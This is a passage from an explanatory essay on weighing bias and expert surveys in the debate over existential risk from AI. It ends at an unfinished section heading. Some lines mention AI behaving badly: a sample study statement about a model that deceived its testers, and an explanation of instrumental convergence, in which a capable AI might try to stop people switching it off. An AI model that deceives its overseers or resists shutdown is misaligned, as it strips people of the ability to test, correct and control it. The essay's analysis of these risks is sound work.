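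Objections to the method should apply whichever way the result came out. Surprise depends on the result, and a surprising result can deserve a second look, as Tappin and colleagues' criticism of result-switching implies. But a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance that the claim is true, has already allowed for her surprise. If the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, she should end at 25%. If she first halves that ratio because the conclusion seems unlikely, she counts the same doubt twice and ends at about 14%.

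A reader can check whether a commentator applies equal standards by finding pairs of studies with similar methods and opposite results, and comparing what he said about each. One mismatch means little, because the studies may differ in some way the reader missed. If he criticises sample size in eight out of ten studies whose results he dislikes and in none of those whose results he likes, he is applying unequal standards. The reader still won't know whether he wants a particular conclusion to be true or started with a strong prior belief in it, but has good reason to discount his reviews either way.

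An assessor can test whether she is biased for or against an author by recording her view before she learns who made the argument. A colleague removes the author's name and rewrites any famous phrases. The assessor writes down how likely she thinks the conclusion is and why, then learns the name and writes both down again. The difference shows how much weight she gave to the author. If she can check every step herself and her estimate still drops from 30% to 20% when she learns that Yudkowsky wrote the argument, she is judging him instead.

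Someone writing a briefing for one camp should finish reading and record an estimate before learning which camp it is for. This is often impossible, because most people already know which side their employer is on. Little and Nunnari suggest, but did not test, that people could become less polarised by arguing against their own views. A campaigner might therefore write the best case for her opponents before opening a new study.

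*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) notes that an AI system analysing data honestly and one looking for support for a preferred answer can reach the same conclusion. Telling them apart requires examining the intermediate steps. An assessor can allow the same check on her own work by logging every search and calculation, including those she abandoned, and her reason for stopping. If the log shows that she rechecked her work only when she disliked the answer, she should also recheck the answers she liked.

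## Testing whether the two sides are equally biased

To find out whether sceptics or concerned people treat evidence unfairly more often, an assessor has to give both camps the same test. Counting the cases she happens to find isn't enough, because she might catch ten sceptics and three concerned people only because she checked more sceptics. Nobody has much experience of running such a comparison for AI, but psychologists have spent decades trying to do so for the American left and right.

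### Why each side sees the other's bias

The accusations themselves are poor evidence, because both sides make them. Among the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues, pessimists said that researchers and institutions deny or avoid the risks of AI because they find them unsettling. On the other side, one guest attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status, and people who invent a mechanism for doom without evidence were compared to religious believers. The same pattern appears in American politics. When psychologists asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican, each party's supporters thought it described the other party much better than their own.

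People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.3 and the average American 6.8. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but these students still rated themselves lower, at about 5.1 on average compared with 5.9 for their classmates. The students in a class can't, on average, be less biased than their classmates, so at least some of them were wrong.

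The students did admit that they procrastinated and feared public speaking at least as much as their classmates did. People notice those failings when they happen, but a biased judgement feels like any other judgement. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that people trust their own introspection more than other people's. They look inward, find no wish to cheat, and conclude that they were fair. They also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so when someone disagrees, they look for something that has distorted the other person's view.

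*Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (Pronin and Hazel, 2023) reports that the blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself, appears across cultures and in high-stakes fields such as medicine, investing and law. AI experts probably have it too. If so, each camp would accuse the other of bias whether or not the two were equally biased, so the accusations are weak evidence on that question, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

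An exception is bias that people have moral reasons for. The psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people often know they are biased in these cases, and feel justified in believing something morally desirable even when they think they lack evidence. A concerned person might feel that it would be irresponsible to dismiss a warning, and a sceptic might feel that it would be wrong to frighten people without proof. Either might admit this bias if asked.

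### Fifty-one experiments on American politics

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined the results of 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. They searched more than 1,500 publications and kept only experiments that asked people to judge nearly identical information and varied whether it suited their politics. In a classic example from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups rated the same methods more highly when the results agreed with them. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more when they thought their own party supported it.

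For each experiment, the team calculated a correlation that would be 0 if people treated welcome and unwelcome information alike, and that rises the more they favour welcome information. It averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Within experiments, the two groups differed by an average of 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. This is good evidence that the two groups are about equally biased on average, because the interval rules out any large difference.

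The bias was modest. Seth Herd estimates in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that a correlation of about 0.25 is roughly the difference between rating a piece of evidence 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale.

But individual experiments varied a lot. In one about health care, conservatives scored 0.45 and liberals 0.11. In one about several social policies, liberals scored 0.54 and conservatives −0.20, meaning the conservatives preferred information that went against their side. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true difference between the two sides' bias in a new experiment could be as large as about 0.18 in either direction, which is not much smaller than the average bias. They suspect that people are most biased about the issues their side cares about most.

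This variation matters more for the AI debate than the average does, because AI risk is a single topic. Even if bias evens out over dozens of political topics, one side could be far more biased about any particular one.

### Baron and Jost's objections

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that left and right are equally biased. Most of the 51 experiments weren't meant to compare the two sides, and Baron and Jost argued that the researchers had chosen topics and materials that tended to hide differences. They also argued that the experiments didn't measure irrational bias, since it can be rational to judge new information by what one already believes. In their view, it makes no sense to discuss bias without some standard of accuracy and consistency. They thought other research showed that good habits of thought were more common among American liberals than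 conservatives.

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), the reply by Ditto and colleagues, treats the original researchers' lack of interest in comparing the two sides as an advantage, because it left them no reason to rig the result. It adds that most psychologists are liberals, so any slant in the choice of topics could just as easily have hidden liberal bias. The experiments covered abortion, gun control, immigration, taxes and many other disputes, and nobody could list every political topic to draw a representative sample. This answers the complaint about topic choice fairly well, but it doesn't remove the wide variation between topics.

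The argument about rationality is harder to answer. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that recorded only people's final opinions, because honest people with different priors should end up with different opinions. They kept experiments in which people judged the information itself. They argued that someone who accepts evidence only when it fits her beliefs could never learn that she was wrong. Some of the results are very hard to explain without bias. People judged the same mark on a ballot paper valid if it was for their own candidate and invalid if it was for the opponent, and they thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it.

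Ditto and colleagues also described results like these to 401 people online, and in every case more than 90% called the judgements biased. This shows how people use the word, but does little to show whether the judgements were irrational. The team conceded that relying on a trusted party can be sensible when a policy is unfamiliar. About half of the 51 experiments varied who supported something rather than its content.

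Baron and Jost's point also affects the comparison between the sides. Each group's score mixes motive with honest surprise, which are hard to separate, so groups with equal scores may not be equally motivated. Two groups could both score 0.25, one because its members engaged in wishful thinking and the other because its members had strong priors and found the unwelcome result hard to believe.

The two teams were asking partly different questions about accuracy. Ditto and colleagues pointed out that two groups can process information equally fairly and still reach different conclusions because they started with different information. For example, a person who reads mostly about safety tests and a person who reads mostly about companies struggling to use AI could each judge everything they read fairly. Comparing the accuracy of their beliefs wouldn't show which of them was biased. But an assessor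 who wants to know whether superintelligence is dangerous cares more about accuracy than about who is less biased.

### A test that rivals designed together

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tried to avoid arguments over methods by settling them first. The team included researchers who had published work supporting each of three hypotheses:

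- **Rigidity of the right:** conservatives change their minds less than liberals in response to evidence.
- **Symmetry:** there is no difference between conservatives and liberals.
- **Rigidity of extremes:** people at both ends of the spectrum change their minds less than people in the middle.

The third can be true along with either of the others. The moderator who analysed the data had not led published work for any of the three.

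The rivals first listed 44 ways psychologists had measured rigidity, from personality questionnaires to tests of reasoning. Each researcher then separately rated every measure for its quality and for how much it overlapped with political ideology. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence for it.

To make the materials fair, the team wrote 26 pairs of political statements, each statement backed by at least some research, and tested them on 2,012 Americans. In one pair, the statements were that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In another, they were that Republicans are more intolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are more intolerant of other political attitudes. Both statements in a pair can be true, because they are not opposites. The team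 also asked how much people trusted 46 possible sources, and used only those that left and right trusted about equally and that every team member accepted.

In the main studies, participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read that research at a particular university supported it, and rated it again. The second study presented the evidence as a blog post and recruited extra participants from the far left and far right.

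| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Average shift towards the evidence, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average shift towards the evidence, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Gap, in standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and these are half that size. Across all 6,181 people, those who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative shifted by about one point less, and those who were one standard deviation more extreme shifted by 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Conservatism made no reliable difference to the shift when the team measured it by people's feelings about particular issues instead of the label they chose.

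The rivals agreed on these numbers but still disagreed about what they meant. Bowes and colleagues report that some scholars will see support for rigidity of the right, because the gap was in the same direction in both studies, while others will see support for symmetry, because the gap was so close to zero. The team had deliberately not decided beforehand how small a difference would have to be to count as no difference, which let each side interpret the result as it preferred. A study of the AI debate should set that threshold in advance.

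The measure has two other weaknesses. First, nobody knew how far a fair-minded person should change their view after reading that a university had found something. Liberals changed theirs more, but they may have gone too far. Second, the study measured rigidity, while the 51 experiments measured favouritism. A stubborn group could barely respond to any evidence, welcome or not, without favouring its own side. Both can reasonably be called bias, and two groups could be equal in one and unequal in the other.

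### The missing study of the AI debate

The nearest experiment is about AI in public services. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, showed Germans the results of invented evaluations. In one, human clerks handling parking permits had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, and an AI system had 202 and 41. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, but a reader who compares only the numbers of satisfied applicants may conclude that the clerks did. Other participants saw the results with the labels swapped, or with neutral labels such as "Municipality A".

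People whose attitudes to AI strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, while those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Feelings about AI can apparently distort even simple arithmetic. But the researchers combined admirers and critics of AI into one scale of how welcome the correct answer was, so the result doesn't show which group was more biased. These groups also differ from the two sides of the superintelligence debate, since someone who fears extinction from superintelligence can still be comfortable with a machine issuing parking permits.

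*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which is closer in subject, asked AI experts to rate statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" before and after a reading. To compare the camps, such a study would also need equally strong readings for each side.

Nobody appears to have published a matched test comparing bias among people concerned about superintelligence with bias among sceptics. Anyone who says that both sides are equally biased, or that the other side is worse, is therefore guessing.

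### How to design it

A team could adapt Bowes and colleagues' method. It would need to include concerned and sceptical researchers and an analyst with no public position. Participants would give their probability for one precisely worded claim, such as the earlier one about AI systems killing or disempowering nearly all humans by 2070, and the team would sort them into camps by their answers. It should also ask whether they welcome AI's transformation of society, because otherwise enthusiasts and people who think AI is overhyped would end up in the same camp.

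The rivals would then write matched statements, perhaps starting from pairs like these:

| Topic | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A newer model deceived its testers more often than the model it replaced | A newer model obeyed its safety rules more often than the model it replaced |
| Security | AI shortened the time attackers needed to break into a test network | AI shortened the time defenders needed to repair a test network |
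| Forecasting | Experts expected AI to pass a certain test later than it did | Experts expected AI to transform a certain industry sooner than it did |
| Bias | Staff at AI companies rated a safety failure as less serious than outsiders did | Staff at safety charities rated a safety failure as more serious than outsiders did |

Each statement would need to name a particular model, test or group so that the team could check it. In a pretest, the team would remove pairs in which one statement seemed much more plausible than the other, and measure how much each camp trusted possible sources. Anthropic or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably fail as a source, while a university or a national statistics office might pass.

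For the main measure, the team could borrow Tappin and colleagues' messages, which are right two times in three and so provide the correct response that Bowes and colleagues lacked. Someone who starts at 50% should end up 67% confident in what the message says, whichever camp she belongs to. Suppose the results are:

| | After a welcome message | After an unwelcome message | Welcome odds ÷ unwelcome odds |
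|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 72% | 60% | 1.7 |
| Sceptics | 69% | 62% | 1.4 |

An unbiased group would have a ratio of 1. Both groups favour their own side, and the concerned do so more, by a factor of about 1.26. Before collecting data, the team should agree on how close to 1 that factor must be for the groups to count as equally biased. For example, they might require the whole confidence interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Without such a rule, a small study that failed to find a difference could be mistaken for proof that there is none.

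Sample size would be a serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, like the one in American politics, a simple comparison needs about 1,600 people on each side. There may not be that many AI experts in each camp willing to take part. With 175 on each side, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The team could recruit members of the public instead, but their biases may differ from those of experts.

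The hypothesis that people at the extremes are more rigid also needs rewording. In politics the middle of the scale is a moderate position, but a 50% chance that humanity will lose control of its future is not a moderate view. A probability near zero isn't necessarily extreme either, since most people rightly give most disaster stories a very low chance. It would be better to ask people how certain they are that their estimate is about right, then test whether the most certain people in each camp change their estimates least.

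The messages would test only one stage of thinking. Herd describes research in which people chose reading that matched their views over reading that didn't, at odds of nearly two to one, and he thinks biases in choosing, judging and remembering evidence roughly multiply. If each of five stages favoured a person's own side by 10%, the combined effect would be about 61%. At 5% per stage, it would be 28%. These figures are rough guesses, but they suggest a small gap between the camps at one stage could matter if it recurred at the others. The team should therefore also let participants choose what to read, and record their choices.

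Finally, participants could estimate how biased they and their opponents would turn out to be. Comparing these estimates with the results would also measure how well each camp recognizes its own bias.

### Equal bias, unequal cases

If someone ran this study and found the two camps equally biased, that wouldn't show that their arguments were equally good. In Kahan's reasoning-test experiment on climate change, which was one of the 51, liberals scored 0.25 for bias and conservatives 0.23. This near-tie has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, and a journalist who cited it to present the two positions as equally supported would be creating false balance.

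Correcting for equal bias doesn't bring the two sides' estimates to the same number either. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%, and each has shifted the odds towards their own side by a factor of three. The sceptic's odds of 1 to 99 should have been 3 to 99, which is about 3%. The concerned person's odds of 1 to 4 should have been 1 to 12, which is about 8%. The corrected estimates are much closer, but the second is still more than twice the first.

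The correction depends heavily on how much each of them shaded their estimate. The last column of the table below gives a midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two corrected odds. Someone who trusted both corrected estimates equally would conclude this midpoint was right.

| Sceptic's shading | Concerned person's shading | Sceptic, corrected | Concerned person, corrected | Midpoint |
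|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | None | 2.9% | 20% | 8.0% |
| None | 3 | 1% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9.2% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The midpoint stays at 4.8% if the two people shade their estimates equally, however biased they are, but it can fall below 2% or rise above 11% if they don't. No experiment has yet shown which row is right. The factor can't be estimated from the political studies, because a difference in how people rate evidence doesn't show how far they have shifted a probability. An assessor who reports the midpoint of 4.8% is therefore assuming the symmetry thesis, and she should say so and include the figures for unequal shading.

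## Reading expert opinion: who was asked and how

An assessor who doesn't know how far two people have slanted their estimates might turn to a large group of experts and hope that their biases cancel out. A concerned person can tell her that AI researchers give a 5% chance of human extinction, while a sceptic can reply that only 3% of them name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Both figures come from surveys with thousands of respondents, but both are easy to misread. To interpret them, she needs to know whom the pollsters invited, how many people replied, how the pollsters worded the question and how much the answers varied.

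### Where the 5% comes from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The paper came out in October 2025, so a reader could mistake two-year-old answers for new ones. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

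In the 2023 round, the pollsters asked everyone how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. They then asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming that human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
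| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The headline "experts give a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that some respondents had other disasters in mind. None of the questions matches the claim about unintended goals and the year 2070. Three of the four don't mention what the AI is trying to do, so they also cover catastrophes that people cause using obedient AI.

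The headline also makes it sound as if the experts agree. A median of 5% only means that about half of them gave 5% or less and about half gave 5% or more. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. Those are also the median and mean of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question, so a concerned person can accurately quote the mean and a sceptic the median.

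### How much the wording matters

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people who answered the question about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those who answered the general question gave a median of 5%. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. But the two groups' answers differed much less than their medians. The share of people answering at least 10% was 51% in the first group and 47% in the second. Because many people choose round numbers, the median jumped from 5% to 10% once that share passed half.

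Questions about dates produced larger differences. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. People who named the year in which human-level AI would become 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

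A different answer format could change the 5%. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair point about the format, but it doesn't show which number people would act on. The lightning example could have pulled answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 could have pulled them up. Until somebody repeats the experiment with AI researchers, an assessor should treat 5% as a rough sign that many of them take the risk seriously, not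 as a measurement precise enough to distinguish 5% from 1%.

### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% answered. It argues that this response rate is normal or high for a survey of this kind, but a normal rate can still leave a lot of uncertainty. Of those who answered, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the people who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to 94%, if they all would have given at least 5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range would take information about the people who didn't reply, which a larger sample wouldn't provide.

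AI Impacts has some evidence about whether concern over AI risk affected who answered its survey. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also offered respondents money, often $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have left in protest at the questions about extinction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower participation probably reduced the survey's overall risk estimate slightly.

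The best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined because they feared such machines, and their median was also 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the median to an influx of worried people. It is weaker evidence on whether sceptics recognised the organisers and stayed away. The mean is also less reliable than the median, since a few extra answers of 90% can raise the mean a lot without moving the median.

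### Ranking a worry is different from estimating a risk

The sceptics' figure of 3% comes from a survey at University College London. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts every survey started. The replies they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

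In one survey, AI researchers were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their 3,718 answers were sorted into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Only 3% named existential risk. In an article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

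That conclusion doesn't follow. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. Karanam's reasoning would also imply that researchers aren't concerned about privacy, which only 4% named. The team put another 4% of answers in a separate category, "alignment and control", and some of those respondents may have been thinking of catastrophe.

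The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven dangers deserved, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked in the lower half of the list. Although 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many AI researchers apparently think the risk is real but not the most pressing one. This supports AlgorithmWatch's complaint about priorities more than it supports the view that the risk is negligible.

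O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally to AI Impacts' approach, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting. AI Impacts answers that governments have to act on guesses anyway, and that its survey refutes the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried. The survey does refute that idea, and it equally refutes the idea that experts agree on doom, whether or not the 5% is accurate.

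Questions about policy don't directly measure beliefs about extinction risk. Someone could favour a slowdown because they worry about unemployment, and someone who fears extinction could oppose one because they expect a less careful country to take the lead. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure the shift.

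### A panel that answers repeatedly

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, whom it surveys repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' survey. The experts on the panel also wrote out their reasons.

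Surveying the same people again makes changes in opinion easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New recruits can't have caused that rise, but the comparison leaves out anyone who had quit the panel.

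The median expert also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Those who assumed this would happen gave a median date of 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could transform the world before it met this standard, so someone who uses a looser definition should expect an earlier date.

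These results contain no estimate of the chance of extinction, so they can't replace AI Impacts' 5% figure. The panel is also fairly hopeful, as 57.5% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The panel's first report shows how a careful survey can still produce a misleading number. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that the institute first presented this average as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the description after readers objected. The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, and in that case they would all see no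 chance of a majority choosing it.

### Who counts as an expert

Headline writers use "expert" for very different groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) reported that most "national security experts" thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents included former government officials and retired military officers. Knowing about acceptable risk in national security doesn't make them authorities on how AI systems develop goals. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey.

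Surveys of people who work on AI can give very different results depending on how respondents are recruited. In a group of forecasters whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likens to "junior AI professionals", three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Among the published researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Some headlines are based on one person's estimate rather than a survey, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026).

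Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general extinction question. Their answers are not 241 independent expert opinions, because developers train these models on much of the same writing, including what people have already said about the risk.

### Do people worry because they know more?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether differences in knowledge explain why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

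Field asked experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. For example, 41% of those who didn't know much about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well.

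People who worry about superintelligence can read this as evidence that learning more makes people more concerned. A researcher who assumes that an off switch will always work may become worried when she learns why a capable AI might try to stop people from using it. If so, part of the sceptics' confidence comes from not having heard the arguments.

Sceptics can reverse the explanation by arguing that people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while people who think the subject is fanciful don't bother to learn its vocabulary. Someone who has never studied astrology may be unable to define its terms, but that doesn't make astrology more credible. They can also point out that the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

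Field's data can't separate these explanations, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers may have produced some of this correlation, since their job requires them to know the vocabulary and attracts people who are worried.

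Field measured participants' concern before and after they read one of four short texts. Three of the texts were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the other was a news article that avoided the subject. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts would worry if they heard the arguments. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for studying a field. A better test would randomly offer researchers either a long course on AI safety or an equally good one on the sceptics' arguments, then measure everyone's views a year later.

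### How choosing a career can create a gap

Safety researchers could be far more worried than other researchers even if studying safety changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 young AI researchers think the risk is high, and that these people are four times as likely as the rest to go into safety research. They are also half as likely to go into capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. If 1% of the unconcerned choose safety and 40% choose capabilities, the numbers are:

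| | Think the risk is high | Don't | Share who think the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Safety research | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Capabilities research | 40 | 320 | 11% |
| Other work | 152 | 472 | 24% |

Half of the safety researchers hold the high-risk view, compared with about 11% of the capabilities researchers, though nobody has learned anything since choosing a job. The 1% and 40% don't affect those shares. If *p* is the share of all researchers who hold the view, and *k* is how many times as likely they are as the others to enter a field, the share in that field is:

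> p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

The same formula applies to nonresponse. If 20% of invited researchers think the risk is high and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey, they will make up 33% of respondents. If they are half as likely, they will make up 11%.

The example means that concerned people can't treat alarm among safety researchers as proof that a closer look reveals danger. The same applies to sceptics who cite calm among the people building AI as proof of safety, and company researchers also have financial reasons to stay calm. But the example doesn't show that learning has no effect on opinion. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people about the risk before they choose a field, ask them again several years later, and keep track of those who leave.

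### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers to the debate can change their minds quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the effect of their own event, held at Harvard in March 2026, by surveying its audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then moderated, questioning him for about 35 minutes with counterarguments he had gathered in advance, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

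About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

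| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the observed split between people who moved up and people who moved down with an even split. This is strong evidence that more people moved up than down, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

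The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their high starting estimates show how unusual they were. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, and a skilled sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the opposite direction. Laypeople's answers to polls about AI risk may therefore depend heavily on whom they heard last. The newcomers also became more confident, so a layperson's confidence is not reliable evidence of long reflection.

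Eight of the ten self-described experts didn't change their estimates, but that doesn't suggest they were closed-minded if they already knew the arguments. The other two lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. To test open-mindedness, researchers would have to show experts evidence they hadn't seen before.

### Questions for any survey

A fair version of the 5% headline would be longer: "In 2023, half of 1,321 AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or less, while 47% put it at 10% or more. About 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part." An assessor can write a similar sentence for any survey by asking the following questions, whichever side cites it:

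1. Whom did the pollsters invite, and what do those people know that bears on this claim?
2. What share of the people invited are in the final count, and what do the pollsters know about the rest?
3. When did people answer, as opposed to when the paper or press release came out?
4. Did respondents estimate a probability, rank their worries or state a policy they favour?
5. Which outcome, deadline and conditions did the question contain?
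6. Did the pollsters try other wordings or answer formats, and how far did the results move?
7. How many people gave answers near zero, and how many gave answers above 10% or 50%?
8. Could people with one view have been more likely to enter the field, or to reply?
9. Who designed and paid for the survey, and did they publish the answers to every question?
10. Would the person citing it trust the same method if the result had gone the other way?

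## Scoring the forecasts each side has made

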